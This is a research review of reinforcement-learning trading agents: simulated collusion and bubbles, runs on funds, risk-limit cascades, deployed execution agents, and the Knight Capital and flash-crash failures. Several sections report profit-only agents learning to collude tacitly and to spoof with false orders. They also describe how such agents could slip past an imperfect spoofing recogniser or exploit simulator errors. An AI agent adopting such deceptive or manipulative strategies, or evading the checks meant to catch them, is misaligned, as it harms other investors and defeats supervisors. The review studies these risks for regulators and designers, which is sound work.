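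In the simulations, the planning agents learned to create such bubbles without communicating. Goldstein reports that their trading amplified movements in the asset's value, while trading by competing speculators or ordinary Q-learning agents in the same market did not. Prices became more volatile, and Goldstein (2026) describes the reversal as "crash-like" in slides for a European Central Bank forum.

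This is harder to coordinate than trading less. Once the price is far above value, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so they may abandon the plan at the peak even if it suited everyone at the start. It is also difficult to punish a speculator for deserting if no large bubble has formed. According to Dou, the agents overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers.

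The learning agents converged on these strategies when trend following was strong, so the danger depends on the other traders as well as the algorithm. Arbitrageurs with more capital could presumably sell into the rise and stop the bubble early. A cap on order size might also help, since these agents trade aggressively, but several agents could each stay below the cap and still move the price together.

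### Learning to mislead other traders

A single agent can also learn to manipulate a market. One method is spoofing, in which a trader places orders it means to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Regulators treat spoofing as illegal. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof, with the aim of helping regulators predict and counter such behaviour.

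Byrd (2023), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, asked whether an agent would discover spoofing without being shown how. He first put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated market and trained a second program to recognise its order patterns. He then replaced the spoofer with a simple reinforcement-learning agent rewarded only for profit. The agent found that spoofing was the most profitable strategy available.

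A capable trading agent will tend to learn to place false orders if they raise profit and its reward doesn't penalize them. It doesn't need to misunderstand its task or intend to deceive.

Byrd then used the recogniser during training to penalise the agent for behaviour that looked like spoofing. Trained this way, the agent avoided spoofing and still made a profit, though less than it could have made by spoofing. He suggests that the method should work for any unwanted behaviour that a program can learn to recognise. This is useful because developers can supply examples of the behaviour instead of defining it exactly.

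The penalty has to be large enough to allow for what the recogniser misses. If spoofing adds 10 to profit and the recogniser detects it 80 per cent of the time, a penalty of 10 costs the agent only 8 on average, so spoofing still pays. The penalty would have to exceed 12.5. Even then, the agent might find a kind of spoofing that is absent from the recogniser's training examples, particularly if they all came from one hand-written program. A recogniser that is too sensitive will flag honest trading as spoofing, because honest traders also cancel orders when prices change.

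Sometimes the profit from manipulating a market comes from a position outside it. Suppose an agent holds a contract whose value depends on a benchmark, such as a share's closing price. It might lose 200 on trades that push up the benchmark and gain 500 on the contract. A reward based on total profit would favour those trades, but a supervisor who saw only the trades in the share might take them for mistakes. To detect the manipulation, supervisors would also need to see the agent's other positions.

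Collusion is harder to penalise than spoofing. An order for 146 units is legal, and it looks suspicious only to someone who knows that a trader acting competitively would have bought 167. A recogniser would need a good estimate of the competitive order, which in a real market depends on private information about the asset's value.

### Collusion or failed learning?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word "collusion", arguing that it means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, whereas according to the study itself there was no agreement, communication or intent.

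Dou and colleagues define collusion in economic terms. Agents collude if they earn more than they would under competition and if each could gain in the short run by deviating, at the others' expense. Investors lose the same amount whether or not the behaviour is called collusion, but the classification matters in court. As Dou and colleagues note, American antitrust enforcers look for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, and these agents provide neither.

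A more technical objection applies to the high-noise result. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and his co-authors showed that pricing algorithms can learn to punish rivals that cut their prices. Dou and colleagues concede that, in that work's terminology, profits from a learning bias may not count as collusion. In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, they explain that such profits arise when the algorithms have limited ability to learn relative to the market's complexity. It is therefore reasonable to describe the result as failed learning that happens to be profitable.

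If so, better algorithms should remove it, and the study contains evidence that they would. In the high-noise market, two agents with a learning rate of 0.1 each scored about 0.8. When one of them used a rate of 0.001, which makes learning slower but more accurate, it scored 1.2 and the other 0.1. When both used 0.001, each scored about 0.2. Each firm therefore has a reason to improve its algorithm, but if both do, most of the extra profit disappears.

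Dou and colleagues doubt that this would happen. In another experiment, they let the agents choose their own learning rates, and the agents settled on high rates that kept their joint profits up. But in practice engineers choose the learning rate. A new firm could also enter the market with a more accurate algorithm, so collusion through biased learning looks fragile wherever firms compete to build better trading agents.

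Price-trigger collusion doesn't depend on poor learning in this way, but it is sensitive to the learning rate and exploration speed. The researchers tried sixteen combinations of the two in the low-noise market. The agents colluded to some extent in all of them, which supports the claim that the result is robust, but in eleven they scored only 0.2 to 0.4. The highest scores came when the two settings were well matched.

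### Would it happen in a real market?

Depending on the experiment, the agents traded for between 20 million and 50 billion periods before their policies settled. At one trade per second during American market hours, that would take between about three and 8,500 years. A firm trading a thousand times a second could finish in about a day to eight and a half years, but only if the market stayed the same throughout, which real markets don't do.

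Firms can train agents much faster in a simulator, but the agents in these experiments learned together in the same market and adapted to each other. Agents that two firms trained separately might not respond to the same price moves, or might accidentally trigger each other's punishments. They could still learn to collude after meeting in a real market, but only if the firms left learning switched on.

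Tables of estimates are also much simpler than the neural networks that large trading problems require. Dou and colleagues chose the simplest version of Q-learning to keep the results easy to interpret. When they let the agents see more past prices and orders, price-trigger collusion became stronger, so short memory did not cause it. The results also held when the market maker used Q-learning, and the agents still colluded when their learning rates differed. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one particular set-up, but all of them used Q-learning, and other methods, such as PPO, might behave differently.

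Goldstein points out that researchers can repeat experiments on algorithms at little cost, whereas recruiting people is expensive, which keeps experiments small. The stronger argument for experimenting on algorithms is that they, unlike people, can't distinguish a laboratory from a market.

There is good reason to trust the simulation results as a description of the algorithms themselves, because a fixed program that receives the same inputs will make the same choices wherever it runs. But a real market would supply different inputs. It has more than two informed traders, none of them knows an asset's exact value, and newcomers can profit from the mispricing that collusion leaves behind. Firms also may not use the algorithms that the researchers tested. The simulations are strong evidence that agents rewarded only for profit can learn to collude without instructions, but they don't show how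 often this happens in practice.

Supervisors could learn more by running similar tests on the algorithms that firms use. They could place a firm's agent in a simulator, force a rival to trade aggressively for one period and see whether the agent retaliates. They could also hide past prices from the agent and check whether it starts to compete. Neither test requires evidence of intent, but both require access to the agent, so market data alone are not enough.

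## Modelled markets: volatility, runs and limits that bind together

Learning agents can unsettle a market even if none of them colludes or tries to manipulate prices. They may all respond to the same price move, or all learn the same mistake. A risk limit that protects each account can also force many agents to sell at once.

### A Q-learner among rational investors

*Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) models a market for one asset that pays a fluctuating dividend. Most traders are rational, risk-averse investors. The rest of the market is a single large Q-learner, which can also represent many algorithms that trade identically.

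The Q-learner keeps track of one number, $Q$, which is its estimate of how much better it is to buy than to sell. In each period it updates

$$Q \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q + 2\alpha R$$

where $R$ is the profit from holding one share, after interest, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The 2 appears because a buyer's gain would have been a seller's loss, so the agent raises one estimate and lowers the other. In the simplest setting, its position in shares is

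$$N = \frac{1-e^{-Q}}{1+e^{-Q}}$$

which always lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $Q$ is zero. A profit of 1 raises $Q$ to 0.2 and the position from zero to 0.10 shares. This buying pushes up the price, which increases the profit and leads to more buying. If each rise in price causes another rise a fifth as large, an initial rise of 1 grows to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25. The model's formula for price volatility has the same form:

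$$\sigma_P = \frac{\sigma}{r}\cdot\frac{1}{1-2\alpha\,\Pi'(Q)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the volatility of dividends, $r$ is the interest rate, and $\Pi'(Q)$ is how much the price rises per unit increase in $Q$. If the feedback term $2\alpha\,\Pi'(Q)$ is 0.5, volatility doubles. As the term approaches 1, volatility grows without limit and no price can balance supply and demand.

The feedback is strongest when the Q-learner's estimated values for buying and selling are close. At a $Q$ of 5, the Q-learner holds almost a full share, and a profit of 1 changes its position by less than 0.005. In one numerical example, where the Q-learner makes up 40 per cent of the market, volatility peaks at more than three times its level without the Q-learner. The cap of one share does not prevent this, because the Q-learner can still move quickly between its largest long and short positions.

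Investors can gain even when volatility rises. In the basic model, rational investors gain because they can predict the Q-learner's trades, and the Q-learner loses money on average. Banerjee and Szydlowski then add investors who need to hedge. In their main example, three quarters of the investors have other income that rises and falls with the dividend, so they want to short the asset to reduce their risk. The remaining quarter want to own it. The short sellers push down the price, and the Q-learner learns that buying is profitable. Its buying raises the price the short sellers receive but reduces the other buyers' profit. As the Q-learner's share of the market grows, both volatility and the average benefit to investors increase.

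A supervisor therefore cannot use volatility alone to measure harm. But the rational investors in this model understand how the Q-learner works and never face a margin call, so they can always trade against it. In a real market, the same price swings might force out investors who have borrowed money.

### Learning to leave a healthy fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, tested whether learning agents would start a run on a simulated mutual fund. Thirty of the fund's fifty investors can either redeem their share now or stay. Redeeming pays 1, while staying pays

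$$2\theta \times \frac{50-1.25\,W}{50-W}$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1, and $W$ is the number of investors who redeem. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to raise 1 in cash, and the investors who stay bear this cost.

If $\theta$ is 0.6, an investor who stays earns 1.20 when nobody redeems but 0.79 when the other 29 do. The best choice depends on what the others do when $\theta$ is between 0.5 and about 0.77. Redeeming is always better below that range, and staying is always better above it.

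Thirty Q-learning investors trained together for 500,000 episodes, in an experiment repeated 25 times. They consistently learned to redeem when $\theta$ was below about 0.558 and to stay when it was above. This is the best strategy for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by tossing a coin.

Anand and colleagues then added default risk. The fund's investments now returned 2 with probability $\theta$ and nothing otherwise, so the average return was the same as before. In theory, this should not change the behaviour of investors who care only about average returns. But the Q-learners tended to redeem at almost every value of $\theta$, even where staying was better whatever the others did. Staying was fully stable only when $\theta$ was 1, meaning the fund could not default.

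The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", the same kind of bias that led Dou and colleagues' agents to avoid large orders after bad luck. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.7 and everyone stays, so staying is worth 1.4 on average. At the study's learning rate of 0.1, each default lowers an investor's estimate of that value by a tenth. Four defaults in a row, which happen about 1 time in 120, reduce the estimate from 1.4 to 0.92, less than the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The investor then stays only when it explores, which it does less and less often. Each investor who leaves also reduces the payoff for those who remain.

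The bias raised the joint profits of those agents, but here it makes the investors poorer. Penalising losses would probably make the run worse, because redeeming carries no risk. A lower learning rate should help. At a rate of 0.01, the estimate would take 34 defaults in a row to fall from 1.4 to below 1.

The researchers also gave the decision to DeepSeek's R1 language model, with a separate call for each investor. Default risk hardly affected its decisions, because it compared average payoffs. But when the best choice depended on the other investors, identical instructions led to different decisions. In some calls the model predicted that the other investors would stay, while in others it prepared for the worst and redeemed. When each investor instead received a slightly different estimate of $\theta$, the model's reasoning was similar across calls and redemptions closely followed the theory.

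This comparison favours the language model because its instructions included the payoff formula, while the Q-learners had to discover the payoffs by trial and error. The experiment shows that the two kinds of agent can fail in different ways, but it does not show that language models would make real funds safer.

### A pilot with three kinds of crypto trader

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of agent on hourly prices of the cryptocurrencies AAVE, ETC and SUI. The "rational arbitrageur" was penalised for volatility and frequent trading, the "manipulator" earned a bonus for trading often, and the "herd-follower" earned a bonus for following recent price moves.

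The herd-followers had the most frequent periods of heavy losses, but these were short. The manipulators had the fewest, but theirs lasted longest. The arbitrageurs' Sharpe ratios were the most stable, although their returns were the most volatile. One version of the arbitrageur stopped trading two of the currencies, apparently because the volatility penalty was too strong.

The study, published in October 2026, is a pilot. The researchers judged the results by looking at charts covering about 1,750 hours per currency. They describe the results in one passage as averages over five random seeds and in another as single runs. They trained each agent separately, including the one they called a "manipulator", on prices that its orders could not affect. The results therefore show how different rewards affect an agent's own losses, but not how the agents affect a market. None of the agents was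 unconstrained, because all were penalised for holding the asset during crashes and none could borrow.

A companion paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), models a market where such agents do move prices. Each period's return is a random shock plus a push from the agents. Herd-followers push in the direction of the last move, and contrarians push against it. If the push equals one standard deviation of the shocks, a fall in a market of herd-followers is followed by another fall 84 per cent of the time, so a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average, compared with 1.2 in a market of contrarians.

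Yet the two markets have the same volatility, VaR, CVaR and trading volume. A supervisor who monitored only these measures could not tell which market was prone to long declines.

Profit-seeking agents in this model never trade against the trend, because they earn more by following it. In one simulation, the share of agents following the trend rose from 40 to 98 per cent, which lengthened the average run of price falls from 2.6 to 3.6 periods. When only 15 per cent followed the trend at the start, almost all of them stopped. Market makers who are paid to take the other side can shorten the runs, but they all leave at once if too many agents follow the trend.

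These results assume that no outside price anchors the market. Aldridge acknowledges that arbitrage with another market could supply the missing opposition. The hourly cryptocurrency prices in the pilot also showed no statistically significant tendency for moves to continue into the next hour.

### When every limit binds at once

A market may become less stable even if every agent in it has a sensible risk limit, because the limits can force all the agents to sell at the same time.

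Suppose a value-at-risk (VaR) limit allows an agent at most a 1 per cent chance of losing more than 2.3 in a day. If returns are normal with a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent, the agent can hold a position of at most about 100. If it holds a position of that size and its estimate of volatility doubles, it must sell half, even if it has lost no money. Its sales push down the price and make recent returns more volatile, so other agents with similar limits have to sell too.

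Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, simulated markets with and without a VaR limit. With the limit, prices were lower on average and more volatile, and these effects were especially strong in crises. They argue that risk rules wrongly treat price movements as independent of traders' decisions, which help to cause them. In their *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, banks that expect trouble act in ways that create it, even though the underlying risks have not changed.

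In simulations in *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability* (2017), cascades of forced selling were more likely when traders estimated volatility from a short recent period or when their VaR limits covered less extreme losses.

A simple cascade shows how much the design can change the outcome. Ten agents hold an asset priced at 100, and each must sell its whole position once the price falls a set percentage below 100. Bad news lowers the price to 95, and each sale then lowers it by another 1.

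| Falls that trigger a sale | Speed of selling | Agents that sell | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for all ten | Immediate | 10 | 85 |
| 5%, 6%, 7% … 14% | Immediate | 10 | 85 |
| 5%, 7%, 9% … 23% | Immediate | 1 | 94 |
| 5% for all ten | One a day | 10 | 93 |
| 5%, 6%, 7% … 14% | One a day | 2 | 93.5 |

Varied limits do not help if they are too close together. When they are one percentage point apart, each sale triggers the next agent's limit. When they are two points apart, the first sale lowers the price to 94, which is still above the next limit, at 93. A larger shock could still start a cascade. If the news had lowered the price to 91, five agents would have sold and the price would have reached 86.

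The last two rows assume that, before each sale, new buyers reverse half of the combined effect of earlier sales. If all ten agents have the same limit, they still all sell, but the price falls much less. With limits one point apart, the partial recovery stops the cascade after two sales. A market-wide halt could help in the same way if it gave buyers time to arrive.

Slower selling is riskier for the individual agent. The last of the ten holds its position for nine days after its limit requires it to sell, and more bad news could arrive in that time. An agent that expects the others to sell also has a reason to go first, which is safest for its own account but can make the market more dangerous.

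A leverage limit can force an agent to sell when the price falls, but a fixed cap on the number of shares it may hold does not. Suppose an agent with capital of 100 holds a position of 300, the most that a leverage limit of 3 allows. A 5 per cent fall in the price leaves it with capital of 85 and a position of 285. The limit now allows only 255, so the agent has to sell 30.

Agents could still face forced sales without the limits. At leverage of 20, a 5 per cent fall would wipe out an agent's capital, and its broker would probably sell the entire position. Starting with smaller positions is safer for both the agent and the market. If each agent in the first row of the table held half as much and its sale moved the price half as far, the price would fall to 90 instead of 85.

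RiPO, whose backtest results are among the best for constrained agents, got nearly all its protection from a volatility limit that tightened after poor returns. If many large funds used the same rule, they would all try to sell in the same falling market.

### Shared errors in AI signals

Agents can also sell at the same time because they make the same mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models investors whose AI systems produce similar errors because they share training data or designs.

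Independent errors mostly cancel in a large group, but shared errors do not. Suppose 100 investors each receive a signal whose error has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the model's similarity parameter $\rho$ is 0.6, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.61, and adding more investors hardly reduces it.

Meng and Chen combine this with feedback from prices to the economy, since a falling share price can make it harder for a company to borrow. They define

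$$r = \frac{\phi\,\rho\,\beta}{\lambda'}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

where $\phi$ is the share of investors using AI, $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback, $\lambda'$ is how far an order moves the price, and $M$ is how much extreme losses are multiplied. In this model, $M$ rises faster and faster as more investors adopt AI. Without feedback, shared errors still make prices more volatile, but $M$ stays at 1.

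In Meng and Chen's derivation, wider use of AI reduces $\lambda'$, which increases $r$. They describe the fall in $\lambda'$ as a loss of market depth, but $\lambda'$ measures price impact, so a lower value means the market can absorb orders more easily. This makes the claim that risk accelerates with adoption hard to interpret, although the argument about shared errors does not depend on it.

The data come from 99.5 million holdings that American institutions reported at the end of each quarter. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between large managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the period up to 2022. It reached 0.131 during the Covid crisis. AI is only one possible cause of the increase. Index investing could have had the same effect, and Meng and Chen try to control for it but accept that they can't rule out every other explanation.

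They infer values of 0.70 for $\phi$, 0.60 for $\rho$ and 0.28 for $\beta$, and conclude that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. This range is calculated from the model, not measured in real crashes. The three values multiply to 0.118, so the result also depends heavily on $\lambda'$, which would have to be between about 0.34 and 0.78 to produce that range. The estimate of $\beta$ is especially uncertain because it may partly reflect investors learning from prices.

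One test compares shared errors with borrowing as explanations. If borrowing were the main problem, institutions would have to sell at different speeds in a crisis, and their returns should diverge. If AI users shared the same errors, their returns should stay about as similar as before. The variance of return differences was 8% higher in stressed quarters than in calm ones for AI users, and 41% higher for other institutions. This fits the shared-error explanation, but quarterly data contain few crises and cannot show who sold first during a crash.

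Meng and Chen also simulated possible remedies. Making the AI signals less similar improved stability modestly, but slowing trading reduced it, because the fast AI traders withdrew and the slower ones could not replace them. Slower selling may therefore help only if buyers remain in the market.

### Separating similarity from missing limits

To find out whether similarity or missing constraints is the greater danger, researchers would have to vary both. They could simulate four markets, one for each combination of similar or varied agents with or without risk limits, and keep the total positions and bad news the same in each. If similar agents with limits caused deep crashes while varied agents without limits did not, similarity would be the main danger. The opposite result would suggest that missing constraints are.

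They would have to measure similarity by how agents trade, because whether agents share software does not reliably predict whether they behave alike. In the mutual-fund experiment, Q-learners with separate tables all learned to redeem too often, while one language model made conflicting decisions when given identical instructions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which such agents herded less than people did, but also evidence that similar prompts can make agents act alike. None of the studies in the survey measured similarity between agents in live markets.

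Supervisors could do this with order records that identify each firm. They could measure how similar firms' trades are in calm periods, then check whether the assets traded by the most similar firms fall further in the next shock. They would have to account for leverage and position size, and check whether prices recover afterwards, since a fall caused by forced selling should partly reverse, whereas one caused by lasting bad news should not.

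A faulty update to a model that many firms use would be an even clearer test. If the firms all started selling when there was no news about the assets and no limits had been triggered, their shared model would be the likely cause.

Aldridge shows that a simple count of how often a rise follows a rise, or a fall follows a fall, can distinguish a herding market from a contrarian one. If the agents' push is a tenth as large as a typical shock, about 2,700 returns are enough to identify the market correctly 95 per cent of the time. But the count would look the same whether the agents were following a trend by choice or selling because their limits forced them to, so price data alone would not be enough to tell these apart.

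## Deployed systems and past failures of trading software

Simulations can show what learning agents might do to a market, but only deployed systems have been tested with real prices and real money. The reinforcement-learning systems that firms have described in detail perform narrow tasks, and none is an unconstrained agent. Two banks built agents to carry out orders that clients have already decided on, and Nasdaq built one to set a waiting time of a few milliseconds. Some of the best-documented failures in automated trading came from software that did not learn, but they show what can happen when a program sends orders faster than people can check them.

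### Aiden: choosing how urgently to trade

Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) launched Aiden in October 2020 for clients trading American and Canadian shares, according to *RBC to Expand AI-Based Trading Platform* (Basar, 2021). A client might ask the bank to buy 100,000 shares by the end of the day. Buying them all at once would push up the price, but if the bank waits, the price may rise anyway. Aiden spreads the purchases over the day.

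RBC Borealis' *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution* describes an agent that chooses only a level of aggressiveness at each step, from buying immediately at the price sellers are asking to doing nothing or withdrawing its existing orders. A separate program turns that choice into orders with exact prices. Aiden bases its decision on several hundred measurements of the market and of its own recent behaviour, such as how many shares it still has to buy.

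The reward compares Aiden's average price with the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of all trades in the share over the period. If VWAP is 50.00 and Aiden pays 49.98 on average, it saves the client 2,000. The client fixes the number of shares, so Aiden can't earn more by raising its stake, as the agent betting on the 60/40 coin could. But it can still trade badly, and paying 50.50 on average would cost the client an extra 50,000, or 1 per cent of the order.

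VWAP is a weak benchmark for very large orders because the agent's own trades count towards it. If an agent makes half the trades in a share at an average of 51.00 and the other half take place at 50.00, VWAP is 50.50, and the agent seems to have overpaid by only 0.50. An agent that accounted for nearly all the trading would match VWAP almost exactly, however far it had pushed the price.

In 2022 RBC added Aiden Arrival, which aims to trade close to the price at the moment the client's order arrives. The agent can't influence that price, so a comparison with it includes the agent's own market impact. RBC Capital Markets (2022) said the new version uses more than 300 inputs and works within "guardrails", which it did not specify.

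RBC Borealis trains Aiden with PPO in a simulator built from past trading data. It is less clear how much Aiden learns once it is in use, because RBC Capital Markets wrote that Aiden Arrival gains experience in real time, while RBC Borealis describes only training in simulation.

An RBC executive told Basar that Aiden performed strongly in tests during the extreme volatility of March 2020. But neither the executive nor the bank's own accounts gave figures, so outsiders can't tell how much Aiden saves clients or how bad its worst orders are.

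### JPMorgan's order-placement agent

JPMorgan's agent, LOXM, also carries out clients' orders but has more choices. Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018) reports a talk by Vaslav Glukhov, who led the bank's research on electronic trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He said the agent decides how many shares to ask for, at what price and for how long. The bank designed it for particular shares, order sizes and market conditions, with many external constraints.

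Later that year, *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018) described the second generation of the bank's order-placement engine, without calling it LOXM. Some of the engine's policies learn a short-term task, such as placing an order that trades at once or one that waits for a better price. Others learn how to combine these over a longer period. The team also restricted the actions available to the agent.

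Their paper explains why a reward alone is not enough. An agent can learn to avoid actions that lower its reward, such as buying so quickly that it pushes up the price. Other actions are wrong only because a client or a regulator forbids them. For example, a client may want purchases and sales to stay roughly equal while the bank rearranges a portfolio. Ignoring that instruction might even improve the agent's prices, so the designers have to build the rule in.

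Bacoyannis and colleagues care about the worst outcomes as well as the average. They discuss ranking actions by expected utility, which can lead an agent to reject a risky action even when its average result is better, as the logarithmic reward does with all-in bets. It is unclear from the paper whether the live engine ranks actions this way.

The bank trained its agents in simulated markets. Bacoyannis and colleagues acknowledge that these simulations cannot reproduce every property of real markets, and they were still trying to imitate how a market responds to the agent's orders. An agent could therefore learn to exploit a mistake in the simulator, as the hedging agents of Buehler and colleagues did, although restricting its actions limits the harm this could do.

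JPMorgan claimed that LOXM far outperformed existing methods in trials, according to Pulse. Neither the conference report nor the paper gives figures to support this. *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank later phased out a different deep-learning model for trading currencies because of its complexity and problems with interpreting data. This shows that a bank may abandon a system it finds hard to explain, though it isn't evidence that the model lost money. Bacoyannis and colleagues note that regulators in some regions require trading algorithms to be explainable.

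### A learned waiting time at Nasdaq

Nasdaq's agent adjusts the rules for a type of hidden order but does not buy or sell anything itself. These orders trade halfway between the best available buying and selling prices. They must wait briefly before trading, which protects patient investors from trading just before the price moves against them. A longer wait gives more protection but makes investors miss more trades.

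Nasdaq used a fixed wait of 10 milliseconds until the American securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), let it use a wait set by a learning agent instead. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) describes the design. Each security starts the day with a wait of 1.25 milliseconds. Every 30 seconds, the agent examines 142 kinds of data and chooses one of five actions: keep the wait the same, or lengthen or shorten it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. In normal conditions, the wait must stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds.

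A fixed rule overrides the agent when prices are unusually unstable. If the midpoint has moved more than a set threshold in the last three seconds, the rule raises the wait to 12 milliseconds for at least 0.75 seconds. Nasdaq sets the threshold so that it would have classed about 1 per cent of the previous day as unstable. The agent alone would need five changes over at least two minutes to go from the shortest wait to the longest, so in a sudden crash nearly all the extra protection comes from the fixed rule. The wait also defaults to 12 milliseconds if the agent fails to send a signal.

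Nasdaq retrains the agent every week while the market is closed, and discards the new version if it would do worse than the old one. Retraining can change how much weight the agent gives each input, but Nasdaq needs the SEC's approval to change the inputs themselves, the permitted range or the override. It also keeps a copy of every version for the regulator. These rules prevent large, unexplained changes, but a version that does better on recent calm weeks could still do worse in a crisis.

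The published results come from a simulation based on the first quarter of 2022, covering 380 securities that made up about 67 per cent of trading in these orders. Compared with the fixed 10-millisecond wait, the agent increased the share of orders that traded by 20.3 per cent and reduced unfavourable price moves after trades by 11.4 per cent. Nasdaq added these figures together and reported a combined improvement of 31.7 per cent, although neither measure improved by that much. Nasdaq (2023) promoted the design as the first exchange order type powered by AI. It also promised to publish monthly statistics on both measures, which would let outsiders compare real results with the simulation.

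### What adoption surveys count

Surveys that ask firms about "AI" reveal little about reinforcement learning. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, studied four large firms that trade with their own money. Its *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* reported that 80 to 100 per cent of these firms' algorithms for widely traded products relied on machine learning. But the full study, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, found no reinforcement learning. The models predicted prices, and other software with a limited set of actions used the predictions to trade.

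The AFM collected this evidence in 2022, when some of the firms said they might use reinforcement learning in the near future, so it may not describe current practice. The regulator also warned that its sample did not represent high-frequency trading in general. It looked only at algorithms that make investment decisions, which excludes agents like Aiden and LOXM that execute decisions made by others. The absence of reinforcement learning in the Dutch study is therefore consistent with its use at the two banks.

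Whether a firm reports using machine learning can also depend on how the question is worded. The AFM gives the example of a firm that denies using machine learning to trade because the software that places its orders follows fixed rules, even though those rules use a price supplied by a learned model.

A more recent and larger survey, the AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), asked a broader question. The AFM sent out its questionnaire in the first half of 2025, and 53 per cent of 323 institutions said they used AI or intended to within a year. Most of the use was for analysing data and processing information, though proprietary traders also used AI to forecast prices and improve their strategies. The 53 per cent would include an asset manager that used a chatbot to summarise company reports, or only planned to.

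RBC now uses the name Aiden for language-model assistants as well as for its trading agent. NVIDIA says the assistants have more than 8,000 users across the bank, but that figure doesn't measure how many orders the trading agent handles.

### Language models with real money

Customers can now connect language-model agents to accounts at Robinhood and Interactive Brokers and have them trade with real money. The results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning from profit, because even if a developer used reinforcement learning to train the language model, the rewards probably had little to do with trading profits. If a customer tells such an agent to make as much money as possible and it borrows heavily and loses everything, the cause could be the instruction, the model's general training or bad luck.

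Short trials are also a poor measure of skill. Over one month, a measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 3.5. A trader with a true ratio of 1, which is high even for a professional, would still do worse than cash in about 39 per cent of months. Running several models at once adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all face the same market that month. Records of each agent's positions would be more useful than a ranking by profit, since they would show directly whether an agent kept increasing its leverage.

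### Knight Capital: orders without a counter

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in the country's listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to code the firm had stopped using in 2003. The code split a customer's order into smaller ones and relied on a counter to stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in its system and did not test whether the old code still worked.

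In July 2012 Knight began installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The software reused a setting that had once switched on older code. A technician forgot to install it on one server, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, customers' orders with this setting reached that server and activated the old code. The old code had no working count of completed trades, so it kept sending orders for trades that Knight had already made.

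In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion of short positions, and lost more than $460 million. The fault also disrupted the wider market. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. The system sent 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw a large position building up when trading began. Their monitoring tool depended on people noticing a problem, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers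 too.

Knight had no automatic limit at the last point before orders left the firm. It checked orders entering the router but did not compare them with what came out. The account that collected the unexplained positions had a $2 million limit, but this limit could not stop the router. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. One of Knight's trading groups did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million under its 2010 market access rule.

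A learning agent could make the same mistake without any flaw in its policy. Suppose an agent has learned to buy 100 shares whenever it holds none and a certain signal appears. If a fault stops reports of completed trades from reaching it, the agent will still observe a position of zero and buy another 100 shares at every step where the signal appears. A safety layer that relies on the same reports would approve every order. The safety layer therefore needs its own count of the orders the firm has sent and the trades it has completed.

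### The flash crash: treating volume as demand

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly investigated the crash and published their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The market was already under stress from the European debt crisis when one investor started to sell S&P 500 futures (CNN Money, 2010).

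The investor wanted to sell 75,000 contracts to hedge shares it already owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the investor set its algorithm to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The algorithm finished within 20 minutes.

The rule treats high volume as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders buy these and quickly resell them to each other, volume might double to 200,000. The algorithm then sells 18,000, although nobody new wants to own the contracts.

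During the flash crash, selling by an algorithm, high-frequency traders and others drove E-Mini futures down by about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In 14 seconds shortly afterwards, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

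The algorithm had no price limit. An instruction to pause if the futures fell 2 per cent below their starting price, for example, would have interrupted the selling. Although this would have been safer for the market, it was not clearly safer for the investor, who would have been left holding unhedged shares as prices fell.

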